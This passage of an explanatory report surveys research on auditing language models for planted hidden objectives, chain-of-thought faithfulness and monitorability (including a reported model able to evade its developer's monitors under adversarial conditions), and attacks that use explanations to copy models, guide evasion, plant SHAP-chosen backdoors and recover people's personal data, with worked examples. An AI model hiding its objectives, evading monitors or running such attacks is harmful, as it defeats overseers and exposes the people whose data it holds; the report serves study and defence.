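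Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking revealing behaviour with unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders to examine the activations.

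This is encouraging evidence that access matters, but it does not show that the three teams succeeded because of interpretability. They also had the training data, which contained documents describing the flaws the model exploited. An outside auditor of a bank's chatbot would normally lack this access, as the fourth team did.

AuditBench, a newer benchmark that Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, makes the case for interpretability look weaker. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user. Asking a model about its planted behaviour does not reveal it. The auditor is an AI agent, which did best with tools that generate many varied prompts for the model. Tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped, but less. Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, so the results depend on the investigator as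 well as the tools. Human experts might make better use of the same internal evidence.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

Sparse autoencoders, the tool that failed to isolate the "playfully" backdoor in TrojAI, turn activations into a much longer list of features and back again. Engineers train the two steps together:

f = max(0, W · h + c), then ĥ = V · f + d

Here h is the original list of activations, f is the list of features, ĥ is an approximation of h rebuilt from those features, and the rest are learned numbers. Training minimises the difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the total activity in f. The penalty pushes most features to zero for any given text. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels the feature, for example "requests to hide something".

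Sparse autoencoders are attractive for security work because nobody has to supply examples of the attack. When examples are available, though, simpler tools seem to do better. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on how well sparse autoencoders detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used for training. Simple linear probes on the raw activations did better and needed little compute. Because of this and other work at the time, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

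In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked at using sparse autoencoders to spot misleading correlations and poor-quality data, both relevant to poisoning. The method initially seemed promising, but the researchers got similar results without it. They add that it may still be useful for other tasks.

It is also unclear whether the features are real parts of the model's computation. Nobody has a list of a large language model's true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Artificial data may differ from real activations in important ways, but an auditor who finds no feature for a hidden objective should not conclude that the model has none.

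These results do not contradict the blind audit. Probes suit the detection of harmful intent because that task has known labels. An auditor may need only one suggestive feature to know where to look next, but still has to confirm what it suggests, for instance by searching the training data or testing the model's behaviour.

### Is written reasoning a usable security signal?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it takes no special tools, and a provider can have another model check every line. Whether this catches attacks depends on how fully the text shows what influenced the answer.

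Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions hints that change their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Like an injected instruction, such a hint is outside text that changes the output, so these results suggest that the reasoning could easily omit an attack too. Both models are now old, and the hints were less conspicuous than many attacks.

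*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests faithfulness another way, by looking for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying each with different reasoning. It found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not completely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on what it had written.

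A security team needs monitorability, which is slightly different from faithfulness. A model's reasoning is monitorable if it contains enough information for a monitor to catch bad behaviour. *Lie to Me* cites work showing that a model can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because its reasoning leaves out key factors.

In the Qwen3-8B sessions, the attack failed 93% of the time when the written reasoning contained an effective defence against the injection. A monitor could treat such reasoning as a fairly good sign that the attack will fail. But in 31% of flagged turns, the reasoning did not discuss the risk. A monitor looking for an explicit mention would have missed these turns, even though the probe had found a trace in the activations.

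Newer models may be harder to monitor. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its model card reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. According to the system card passages in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, OpenAI measured how much the model's reasoning revealed about its own misbehaviour, both under normal conditions and when OpenAI encouraged the model to evade the monitor.

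OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. It cautions that the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and that OpenAI has seen no sign of the model hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. These results don't measure how often Astra's reasoning would reveal a prompt injection, so a company using Astra in an email assistant would have to test that separately.

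The model's design could become a further obstacle. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra alarmed several AI safety experts. This design passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it produces any text. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read the steps behind an answer, though they were not necessarily claiming that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

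Even if written reasoning remains readable, providers have reason to restrict who sees it, because the full text can help someone copy the model, though they can still let their own monitors read it. Users who see the reasoning should treat it with some care, since a persuasive explanation of an answer can be wrong about how the model produced it.

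## How much do explanations help someone copy or evade a model?

An explanation can save an attacker nearly all the work of copying a simple model. One to three letters can be enough to rebuild the benefit office's whole scoring rule. With large neural networks, explanations mostly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, and in some experiments they barely help. A copy can be worth money to a competitor, and a cheat can use it to test thousands of false claims without the office seeing them.

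### Copying the benefit office's rule

The imaginary office flags a claim when s = 0.5a + 0.2b − 0.3c − 1 is above 0, where a is the income discrepancy in hundreds of euros, b the number of changes to the claim and c the years in the job. One gradient gives an attacker all three weights. If the letter also states the claimant's score of 1.4, the attacker can subtract the weighted sum of her figures, 2.4, to get the constant, −1.

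A counterfactual reveals almost as much. The claimant's figures were (4, 5, 2), and the nearest unflagged point was (2.16, 4.26, 3.11), a step of (−1.84, −0.74, +1.11). The shortest path from a point to a flat surface is perpendicular to it. The weights of a linear rule are also perpendicular to its boundary, so the step must be a multiple of the weights. The attacker reverses the signs and writes the boundary as

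1.84a + 0.74b − 1.11c = k

The counterfactual lies on the boundary, so he puts its figures into the equation and finds that k is 3.67. Dividing the equation by 3.67 gives 0.50a + 0.20b − 0.30c = 1.00, which is the office's boundary. He can now predict every decision, but he cannot recover the scores, because a rule with every number doubled would have the same boundary.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear classifiers in general, including logistic regression, a common method for credit scoring. One exact counterfactual is enough if the distance measure is smooth, like the straight-line distance used here. The attacker also needs to know which side of the boundary the model flags, which the claimant's letter already states.

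Other distances reveal less at a time. If the office simply adds up the changes to each feature, the nearest counterfactual can change only the feature with the largest weight. For this claimant, that produces the more useful advice from earlier, a discrepancy of 120 euros with everything else the same. One such letter gives a single point on the boundary. But suppose the attacker sees three:

| Changes to the claim | Years in the job | Discrepancy that would clear the claim |
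|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 120 euros |
| 4 | 2 | 160 euros |
| 5 | 1 | 60 euros |

One change fewer raises the highest discrepancy the office accepts by 40 euros, and one year fewer lowers it by 60. The limit is therefore 200 − 40b + 60c euros, which is again the complete rule. With this kind of distance, the general method of Otto and colleagues needs one more query than there are features, so four here. It uses the extra query to find the direction in which the counterfactuals move, which these letters already show.

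The proofs assume that the counterfactuals are exact, that the attacker knows how the office measures distance, and that the features can take any value. All three assumptions may fail for real letters. If the office rounded the first counterfactual to (2, 4, 3), the same calculation would give 0.4a + 0.2b − 0.2c = 1. This copy would clear a claim with a discrepancy of 300 euros, no changes and one year in the job. The real rule would flag that claim, so a cheat who trusted the copy would be caught.

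### Working with inexact counterfactuals

Most programs that generate counterfactuals stop somewhere past the model's boundary instead of on it. An attacker can still train a copy on the original cases and their counterfactuals, but the copy's boundary tends to be in the wrong place. Suppose a model flags claims that score above 0, and the attacker knows only that a claim scoring 1.4 was flagged and its counterfactual, scoring −0.1, was not. A copy trained to keep its boundary as far as possible from both cases would place it halfway between them, at 0.65, and wrongly clear every claim between 0 and 0.65.

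*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) corrects this by sending the counterfactual back and asking for its own counterfactual. That second answer lies just on the other side of the boundary, perhaps at 0.1. The halfway point between −0.1 and 0.1 is 0, where the line belongs. The method works only if the service will also explain how a successful applicant could have failed. Wang and colleagues admit this is an unusual request, though such an explanation could tell a borrower what to avoid.

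### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest comparison of these attacks. They searched for studies up to August 2026 and cover 25, of which 13 concern model extraction. The others use explanations to learn about people, through membership inference and model inversion.

The review classifies attacks by how the attacker gets the explanation:

| Route | What it could mean at the benefit office |
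|---|---|
| The system releases it to whoever sends the query | The attacker files a claim and reads his own letter |
| The attacker derives it | He compares the outcomes of several claims and works out the reasons |
| Someone else's explanation leaks | He finds a letter that a claimant has posted online |
| Privileged access | A contractor uses the office's debugging tools |
| The operator publishes an explanation of the whole model | He downloads a simplified version of the rule |

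Oksuz and colleagues also define how much leakage an explanation is responsible for:

extra leakage = attack success with the explanation − attack success without it

To measure how much an explanation helps an attacker, the attacker's other knowledge and number of queries have to stay the same. Many studies introduce a better attack method together with the explanation and then compare the result with an older attack, so the improvement could come from either the method or the explanation.

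Researchers usually judge a copied model by its accuracy on the original task or by how often it agrees with the original model. These measures can differ because a copy could be as accurate as a bank's model but make mistakes on different applicants. That would be good enough for a competitor, but not for someone trying to predict the bank's decisions.

### Copying neural networks with gradients

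A gradient also reveals a lot about a small neural network. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues analyse networks with one hidden layer of h units. Such a network's output is like a sheet of paper with straight folds. The gradient is constant on each flat piece and changes only at a fold, and each fold comes from one hidden unit.

The attacker picks two points and asks for the gradient at each. If the gradients differ, a hidden unit switches on or off somewhere between the points, so the attacker keeps halving the distance until he has two very close points on either side of the switch. Subtracting one gradient from the other gives that unit's weights, apart from their sign, which a second stage works out. For a network with h hidden units, the attack takes roughly h log h queries, however many inputs the network has. Without gradients, the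 number of queries also grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the outputs and gradients of the original. On MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, the copy of a convolutional network needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only predictions. But a gradient query returns far more data. Each picture has 784 pixels, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers.

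Gradients helped less as the models grew. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger image classifiers, they cut the number of queries about tenfold, for a target of only 75% accuracy. They helped very little when the attacker guessed the wrong design and tried to copy VGG11 with a ResNet-18.

These attackers had suitable pictures to send, but *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) describes an attacker who has none. This attacker trains a second network, a generator, to invent pictures on which the copy and the original disagree, because those teach the copy the most. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement changes when a picture changes slightly. Earlier attacks estimated this with extra queries, while MEGEX gets it from the gradient explanation.

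On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, MEGEX produced a copy with 92.3% accuracy after 20 million queries, compared with 80.6% for the earlier method. Because both methods used the same number of queries, the difference roughly measures the extra leakage. In a later version of the study, summarised by Oksuz and colleagues, MEGEX needed only 2.5 million queries to match the accuracy of the earlier method after 20 million.

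That is a large saving, but the attack still takes many queries. At one query a second, 2.5 million queries would take 29 days. In the 2021 experiments, some copies failed to learn at all, and Miura and colleagues restarted any that were below 40% accuracy after 10 million queries. A real attacker would need extra queries to cover those failures.

### Copying credit and income models with counterfactuals

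Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used data closer to the decisions citizens face. Their target networks predicted whether people in a US census earned more than $50,000, whether offenders would reoffend, and whether Taiwanese credit card users would default. The attacker sent cases to each network, collected one counterfactual for each case, and trained a copy of the network on the cases and counterfactuals.

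When an attacker made 1,000 queries using cases similar to the training data, the copies agreed with the originals about 94% of the time on the census data, 93% on reoffending and 98% on credit. When the attacker knew only how common each value was, such as the share of people with a doctorate, agreement on the census data was still about 93%. Without this knowledge, agreement fell to about 85%. Knowing the network's design made little difference. Receiving several varied counterfactuals per query helped the attacker further.

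An attack without counterfactuals reached only 81% agreement on the census data after 8,059 queries. This comparison probably exaggerates what the explanations contributed. The copy made without them had an accuracy of 76%, about the same as always predicting an income below $50,000, which is correct for roughly three-quarters of the people in that dataset. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that counterfactuals automatically balance the two classes, because every case comes with one that received the opposite decision. An attacker could also balance the classes without explanations by giving more weight to the rarer answer, so a fair comparison would include an attack that does this.

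An attacker can copy some nonlinear models exactly. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes the first attack that uses counterfactuals to rebuild decision trees and groups of trees so that the copy gives the same answer for every input. A decision tree divides all possible claims into boxes with straight walls, such as "discrepancy above 150 euros" and "more than three changes". The nearest counterfactual lies just beyond a wall, so each answer shows the attacker where one wall is and where to look next. Oksuz and colleagues report that in many settings the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an older attack on trees.

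This attack depends on finding the true nearest counterfactuals, which are hard to compute for large groups of decision trees. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares several exact methods on ten datasets and announces plans for a free software library that includes them all. Better tools would give applicants more precise advice but also make the attack's main assumption more realistic.

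### Where explanations add little

LIME and SHAP give an attacker less direct information than a gradient or an exact counterfactual. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023), earlier work by the three researchers who wrote the review, uses LIME and SHAP explanations to decide which features to change in the next query. It needed only 100 queries to make a very similar copy of a logistic regression on breast cancer data. To copy complex decision trees, the attacker needed a larger and more varied set of data.

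The method failed on images when LIME and SHAP scored individual pixels. Unlike a claimant's income, a single pixel usually means nothing by itself, so a list of important pixels gives the attacker little idea of what to try next.

The review also describes an experiment in which Yan and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers with and without the explanations. Explanations added 1.25 percentage points to the copies' accuracy on MNIST and 1.53 on pictures of clothing, but 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Explanations can therefore help more on harder tasks, perhaps because the copies for the two easier tasks were already so good that there was little left to gain.

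Processing a gradient before releasing it sometimes makes it less useful to an attacker, but not always. SmoothGrad gave practically no protection in Milli and colleagues' experiments. With MEGEX, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped the attacker on two simpler image datasets but were less effective on CIFAR-10. An operator cannot assume that an explanation is safe just because it looks smoother or less detailed.

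### Defences and their limits

The most obvious defence is to limit the number of queries. This works best against attacks like MEGEX, which send millions of pictures, far more than any ordinary customer would. But the counterfactual attack on the census model needed only 250 queries to reach over 90% agreement. The attacker can prepare these in advance, so they form no suspicious sequence, and could split them across 50 accounts sending five each. At the benefit office, three letters to three apparently unrelated claimants would look normal.

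Owners can also hide a watermark, a distinctive pattern of answers that a copy will inherit, in a model. If a rival sells access to a copy, the owner can test it for the pattern. The owner can't do this if the rival keeps the copy private.

Another defence is to alter the explanation slightly. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment in which small perturbations changed the attack's accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on one set of images and 0.65 on another. This is discouraging, but the defence could only remove what the explanation contributed to the attack. If that contribution was small, even removing it completely would have had little effect.

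Counterfactuals can be made less precise too. Otto and colleagues study robust counterfactuals, which lie a fixed distance inside the favourable side of the decision boundary, so that a small change in someone's circumstances will not reverse the decision. Under distance measures that lead to counterfactuals changing one feature at a time, an attacker needs twice as many queries to copy the model, because each counterfactual requires an additional query that returns only a decision. An increase from four queries to eight would hardly stop an attacker, and the calculation assumes that the attacker knows the safety distance. Robust counterfactuals are still better advice for the claimant.

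Differential privacy adds carefully measured randomness so that an output hardly depends on any one person's record. Ezzeddine and colleagues built it into a program that generates counterfactuals. According to the review, this reduced the copy's agreement with the original model to near the level of an attack without counterfactuals, while the counterfactuals kept some of their usefulness. This is the most promising result among these defences, but differential privacy formally protects the training records, not the model. The researchers observed the protection against copying in their tests, so a different attack might copy the model more closely.

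Random errors also affect honest people. Suppose the office's figures are typically off by 20 euros, and it tells the claimant that 130 euros would clear her. She finds the mistake in her records and reports a discrepancy of 130 euros, but the office flags her again because the real limit is 120. An attacker who collects 100 independently randomised letters about the same claim can average them and reduce the typical error to 2 euros. The office could prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same claim, but the attacker might then submit slightly different claims.

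### Why switching explanations off is not enough

An attacker who sees only decisions can often work out the explanation himself. Suppose he wants to find the highest discrepancy the office accepts for a claim with five changes and two years in the job. He starts with 0 euros, which passes, and 400 euros, which does not. He then tries 200, 100 and 150, halving the remaining range each time. He finds the limit to within a euro in nine queries. Doing this for all three claims in the earlier table takes 27 queries instead of three letters.

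If the system returns a score, he needs only four queries. He submits the original claim and then three more, each with one figure raised by one unit. The scores are 1.4, 1.9, 1.6 and 1.1. Subtracting the first score from each of the others gives the weights, which are 0.5, 0.2 and -0.3. LIME works in much the same way.

For neural networks, the attacker can train a rough copy, run an explanation method on it, and use the results to improve the copy. Oksuz and colleagues report that in one study, explanations generated this way gave part of the advantage of explanations from the real model. These explanations cannot contain more information about the model than the answers the attacker has already collected, but they help the attacker use those answers well.

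Withholding explanations therefore makes copying a model harder but rarely impossible. Whether that matters depends on how much time and effort each query takes. A lender whose website gives instant quotes would gain little, because someone could collect 27 quotes in a few minutes. A benefit office that takes weeks to answer each claim and checks every claimant's identity might gain a great deal. In both cases, withholding explanations hurts applicants who want to know what went wrong.

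### Reasoning text as training material

The written reasoning of a language model can also help someone copy it through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If a rival collects only final answers, a difficult mathematics problem may yield a single number to learn from. The full reasoning provides hundreds or thousands of words that show a way to reach that number. The text can be useful even if it isn't faithful to how the original model reached its answer, because the rival only wants a model that solves problems.

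DeepSeek demonstrated the effect in the 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* paper. It trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, most of them with written reasoning. A model with 32 billion parameters trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems from a US mathematics competition. A model of the same size that learned by trial and error, without R1's examples, solved 47%.

Providers therefore have a commercial reason to show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI named competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the full reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model. A summary can tell users roughly how the model approached a question while leaving out the detailed steps that a rival would train on. But users and outside researchers then cannot check those steps.

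In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. Each account averaged about 670 messages, which helps explain why per-account limits are a weak defence. Some prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led there. This is another example of the attacker-derived route, because it produces training material without access to the hidden reasoning. Google reported the same month that someone had sent more than 100,000 prompts designed to make its Gemini models reveal their full reasoning, and said it had detected the attempt and reduced the risk.

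These accounts come from the companies themselves, which have an interest in how governments treat their competitors. Neither report measures how much the reasoning added beyond the answers, which would be needed to show leakage as the review defines it. Oksuz and colleagues say that researchers have barely studied privacy attacks on the explanations of language models, so there is not yet a comparison for these models like the one between 10 gradients and 1,000 predictions.

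### Evasion and poisoning

Someone trying to cheat the benefit office can use the letter about 120 euros without copying the model. A copy of the rule lets them do the same for any claim, even one they have never received a letter about. If the model is a neural network, they can use the copy's gradients to look for the smallest change that reverses a decision, then submit only the final claim.

A copy that usually agrees with the original model may still not be accurate enough to help someone evade it. The 94% agreement is an average over ordinary cases, most of which are far from the decision boundary, where copying is easy. Someone trying to evade the model wants to change as little as possible, so their case will end up close to the boundary, where the copy is most likely to be wrong. None of the extraction results above measures how often an evasion developed on the copy would work against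 the original.

Research on evasion suggests that explanations help attackers. In *EG-Booster* (2021), Amich and Eshete used feature attributions to decide which changes to an image were worth making. This raised the success rate of existing evasion attacks while altering less of the image.

Explanations can also guide poisoning. Severi and colleagues (2021) used SHAP to choose the features and values for a backdoor trigger in malware detectors. They added harmless files containing the trigger to the training data, without changing any labels, and the detectors learned to treat files with the trigger as safe. The attacks worked on Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. One defence, XRand, randomises the feature attributions that the system releases. Its developers tested it against attackers who use explanations to design a backdoor, but Oksuz and colleagues found no published test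 of whether it also prevents copying.

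## Can an explanation expose personal data?

An explanation can expose personal data about the people whose records the operator used to train the model, and about the person whose decision it explains. At the imaginary benefit office, the people in the training data are those it once investigated for fraud. Attacks on training data work well against some models and no better than guessing against others. Attacks on the person who received the decision can recover her data exactly, sometimes with only a copy of her report and some arithmetic.

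### The spread of the attribution values

Membership inference works because many models behave slightly differently on their training records than on new ones. Training increases a model's confidence on its training records, which pushes the decision boundary away from them. New records are more likely to lie close to the boundary.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, showed that a gradient explanation can reveal this difference. Near the boundary, a small change in the input changes the output a lot, so the gradient contains large and widely spread values. Far from the boundary the output hardly moves, and all the values are close to zero. The attacker calculates

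spread = sum of (value − mean value)² over all features

and guesses that the record was in the training data if the spread is below a threshold.

Suppose the office turns its score s into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−s). The gradient is then p(1 − p) times the three weights. For a claim on the boundary, that gives (0.125, 0.05, −0.075) and a spread of 0.02. For a claim with a score of 4, it gives about (0.009, 0.004, −0.005), and the spread is 200 times smaller. A rule with three weights is too simple to fit individual records closely, so here the spread shows only how clear-cut the claim is. With a large neural network, which can fit individual records, the spread can also give some evidence of whether the claim was in the training data.

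To choose the threshold, the attacker trains "shadow models" on similar data, so he knows which records were used to train them. In the experiments, a threshold chosen with three shadow models worked nearly as well as the best threshold.

Half the records in these tests came from the model's training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack beat guessing on shopping histories with 600 features and on Texas hospital stays with 6,170. It failed on census incomes and on the readmission of diabetic patients. Overfitting accounts for much of the difference. The model of hospital stays was right about 98% of its training records but only 52% of new ones, while the census model scored 85% on both. The models trained on photographs also overfitted badly, but the attack failed on them because the spread varies so much from one picture to the next.

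LIME and SmoothGrad explanations did not help the attacker. Shokri and colleagues suspect that this is a flaw in the methods, which query the model on artificial inputs unlike any real record and so may miss what the model has memorised. Their LIME test was also small, and the gradient attack failed on the shopping data at that size too, so the result is weak evidence that LIME is safe.

An attack that combined the explanation with the model's confidence and its error on the record worked no better than one that used only the strongest of the three. A service that already returns probabilities may therefore leak little more by adding explanations. A refusal letter normally gives a decision and reasons but no probability, so an attacker may have only the reasons to work from.

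### The distance to a counterfactual

If training has pushed the model's decision boundary away from a person's record, the nearest counterfactual should also be further from that record. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) presents an attack that is based on this idea and needs only one counterfactual for each person.

Some people are far from the boundary whether or not their records were in the training data, so a better version of the attack estimates what distance is normal for each person. To test the claimant's record, the attacker trains shadow models without it and measures the distance to her nearest counterfactual in each. Her nearest counterfactual was 2.27 units from her actual figures. Suppose the office had used a neural network, and the distance was typically about 1.5 in the shadow models and above 2.1 in only 1% of them. Because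 2.27 is unusually far by comparison, the attacker would guess that her record was in the training data.

The strongest result on real data came from a model of home-equity credit lines. The attack had an AUC of 0.679 and identified 5.13% of the members while misclassifying 1% of the non-members as members. On the census and diabetes data, the AUC was between 0.50 and 0.51, which is practically chance.

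That strongest result came from reversing the test, because members had *nearer* counterfactuals. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that this was caused by CCHVAE, the program that generated the counterfactuals. It learns from data what realistic applicants look like, and generators of this kind tend to produce examples close to the records they learned from. If so, the leak came more from the explanation program than from the credit model, and a bank that protected only its model would have missed it.

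In tests on artificial data, the attack became much stronger as the number of features grew, so a claim form with a few dozen entries is a fairly poor target. But the type of data also matters. In an experiment by Ezzeddine and colleagues, cited by Oksuz and colleagues, counterfactuals raised the accuracy of membership inference on recordings of brain activity from 58% to 77%.

### Why low false-positive rates matter

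An attack's average accuracy can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of the members with certainty and guesses about everyone else. On a test where half the records are members, its accuracy is 50.25%, which looks harmless even though that 1% is completely exposed. Another attack could reach 60% accuracy without identifying anyone with certainty.

False positives also matter because members, like backdoored models, are usually rare outside experiments. Suppose a blackmailer has a list of 100,000 residents, 1,000 of whom the office has investigated. With the rates from the credit-line experiment, he would identify 51 of them and wrongly accuse 990 others, so about one accusation in 20 would be right. If he could instead find 5% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, he would identify 50 and wrongly accuse 99, so about a third of his accusations would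 be right.

The people an attack identifies may also be atypical. Oksuz and colleagues note that records that are unusual or difficult for the model leak more than others. They want researchers to report how leakage varies between records, as well as the share of members identified at false-positive rates of 1% and, where the sample is large enough, 0.1%.

### Erasing what the explanation highlights

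An attacker can also use an explanation to decide what to change in an input. *Please Tell Me More*, by Liu, Wu and colleagues, describes an attacker who uses a photograph's heat map to replace its most important pixels with values estimated from their neighbours. The attacker records how the model's confidence falls as more pixels are replaced, then repeats the process starting with the least important pixels. Confidence tends to fall faster when important pixels are replaced in a training picture than in other pictures, perhaps because the model relies more heavily on a few key details in pictures it was trained on. The difference remains even when the model's initial errors on the pictures are similarly small.

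The table shows results for CIFAR-100, with the older attacks working under the same assumptions about what the attacker has.

| Attack | AUC | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Older attacks, no explanations | 0.70–0.73 | 0.2–0.5% |
| New attack, no explanations | 0.935 | 3.9% |
| New attack, explanations from the attacker's shadow model | 0.915–0.931 | 2.2–3.7% |
| New attack, explanations from the target model | 0.932–0.940 | 4.3–5.2% |

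Most of the improvement comes from the new way of querying the model. When the attacker had no explanations and instead replaced segments of similar colour or texture, the AUC was about the same as with explanations. Oksuz and colleagues give 0.915–0.931 as the representative result for explanations, but those figures come from the shadow-model test. On this dataset, the target's own explanations added 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to the share of members found. They made more difference on CINIC-10, another image dataset, where the share rose from 0.5% to about 2%.

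SmoothGrad gave the highest share here, 5.2%, although it had been useless to the attacker in Shokri and colleagues' experiments. Testing can therefore show that an explanation method is safe only against the attacks tested. Liu and colleagues also found that methods with more accurate explanations tended to leak more. If this holds generally, an operator can't choose a method that is best for both users and privacy.

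### Explanations that contain training records

An explanation based on influence functions can leak records directly, because it may list the training records that most affected a decision. If the benefit office attached the most influential past cases to a claimant's letter, it would show that claimant other people's files.

Shokri and colleagues found that when a model was queried with a record from its training data, the explanation often included that same record. An attacker who submits a person's record and gets it back therefore knows for certain that it was in the training data. By choosing queries carefully, the researchers recovered almost all of some datasets that had many features. Records from minorities were at particular risk because unusual records tend to have more influence on the model.

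Publishing a simplified version of the whole model can also expose personal data. Oksuz and colleagues cite work by Naretto and colleagues in which the simplified version revealed more than the original did about whose data was used in training.

### Recovering the claimant's own figures

The claimant's SHAP values were 1.0, 0.4 and −0.3, each of them a weight times her distance from the average. An attacker who knows the weights (0.5, 0.2, −0.3) and the averages (2, 3, 1) can reverse the calculation:

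figure = average + SHAP value / weight

- Income discrepancy: 2 + 1.0 / 0.5 = 4
- Changes to the claim: 3 + 0.4 / 0.2 = 5
- Years with current employer: 1 + (−0.3) / (−0.3) = 2

He now knows that she has a discrepancy of 400 euros, made five changes and has been in her job for two years. These are exactly the figures on her form.

He doesn't need to know the weights or averages beforehand. Suppose he files two claims of his own, one with all three figures at 0 and one with all three at 1:

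| Feature | SHAP value when the figure is 0 | SHAP value when the figure is 1 | Claimant's SHAP value | Her figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income discrepancy | −1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Changes to the claim | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Years with current employer | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 2 |

Each unit of discrepancy adds 0.5, so going from −1.0 to 1.0 takes four units. The other two rows work the same way. Toma and Kikuchi, as summarised by Oksuz and colleagues, show that exact recovery is possible for linear regression in general when the Shapley values are exact.

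Even the sentence "a discrepancy of 120 euros would have cleared you" can reveal how many changes a claimant has made. The highest discrepancy the office accepts is 200 − 40b + 60c euros, for b changes and c years in the job. If this limit is 120 euros, the claimant must have made two changes with no years in the job, five with two years, eight with four, and so on. Anyone who knows how long she has worked there can work out the number of changes.

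The claimant already knows her own figures, so the danger is that other people will see the report. She might post it online to ask for advice, or a thief might copy it from the office's archive. If she posts it, she might black out the form but leave the bar chart of SHAP values visible, because the chart seems to describe the office's system, not her.

### Commercial services, images and hidden attributes

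Most models are not linear, and commercial services usually estimate SHAP values by sampling. In *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024), Luo and colleagues nevertheless recovered inputs from them. Their attacker sends his own inputs to the service, learns how they relate to the returned SHAP values, and uses that relationship to infer the inputs behind someone else's report. This is easier if he has data similar to the victim's. Without such data, he can still exploit the nearly linear relationship that often holds over a short range between an important feature and its SHAP value.

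According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attacks worked on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable models, and the attacker recovered important features more reliably than unimportant ones. Leaving minor features out of a report would therefore still expose the features that are easiest to recover, which are also the ones the person most needs to hear about.

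Zhao and colleagues, also covered in the review, reconstructed private images from a model's output and a heat map. A heat map has the same layout as the picture it explains, so it helps an attacker work out where things were in the picture. Their reconstruction network preserved this layout and did better than attacks that used only the output. Providing a separate heat map for each possible class increased the risk. Turning heat maps off reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the attacker can train a model to produce substitutes. Even a poor reconstruction can expose someone, because a blurred face may still be recognisable.

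Explanations can also reveal an attribute that the claimant never disclosed. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (2022), by Duddu and Boutet, tests whether an attacker can infer race or sex from feature attributions. Across four datasets and four kinds of model, the attacker guessed more accurately from the attributions than from the model's predictions. The attack still worked when race and sex were removed from the data, because other features were correlated with them. At the benefit office, frequent changes to a claim might be more common among single parents, so a high attribution for changes would suggest that the claimant is a single parent.

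It is less clear how much such an explanation reveals to someone who already knows other things about the person. Oksuz and colleagues say researchers should compare these attacks with guesses based on how common the attribute is and on the correlated features alone. A neighbour who knows that the claimant changes jobs every few months may learn little more from the claimant's SHAP values.

### Attacks outside research

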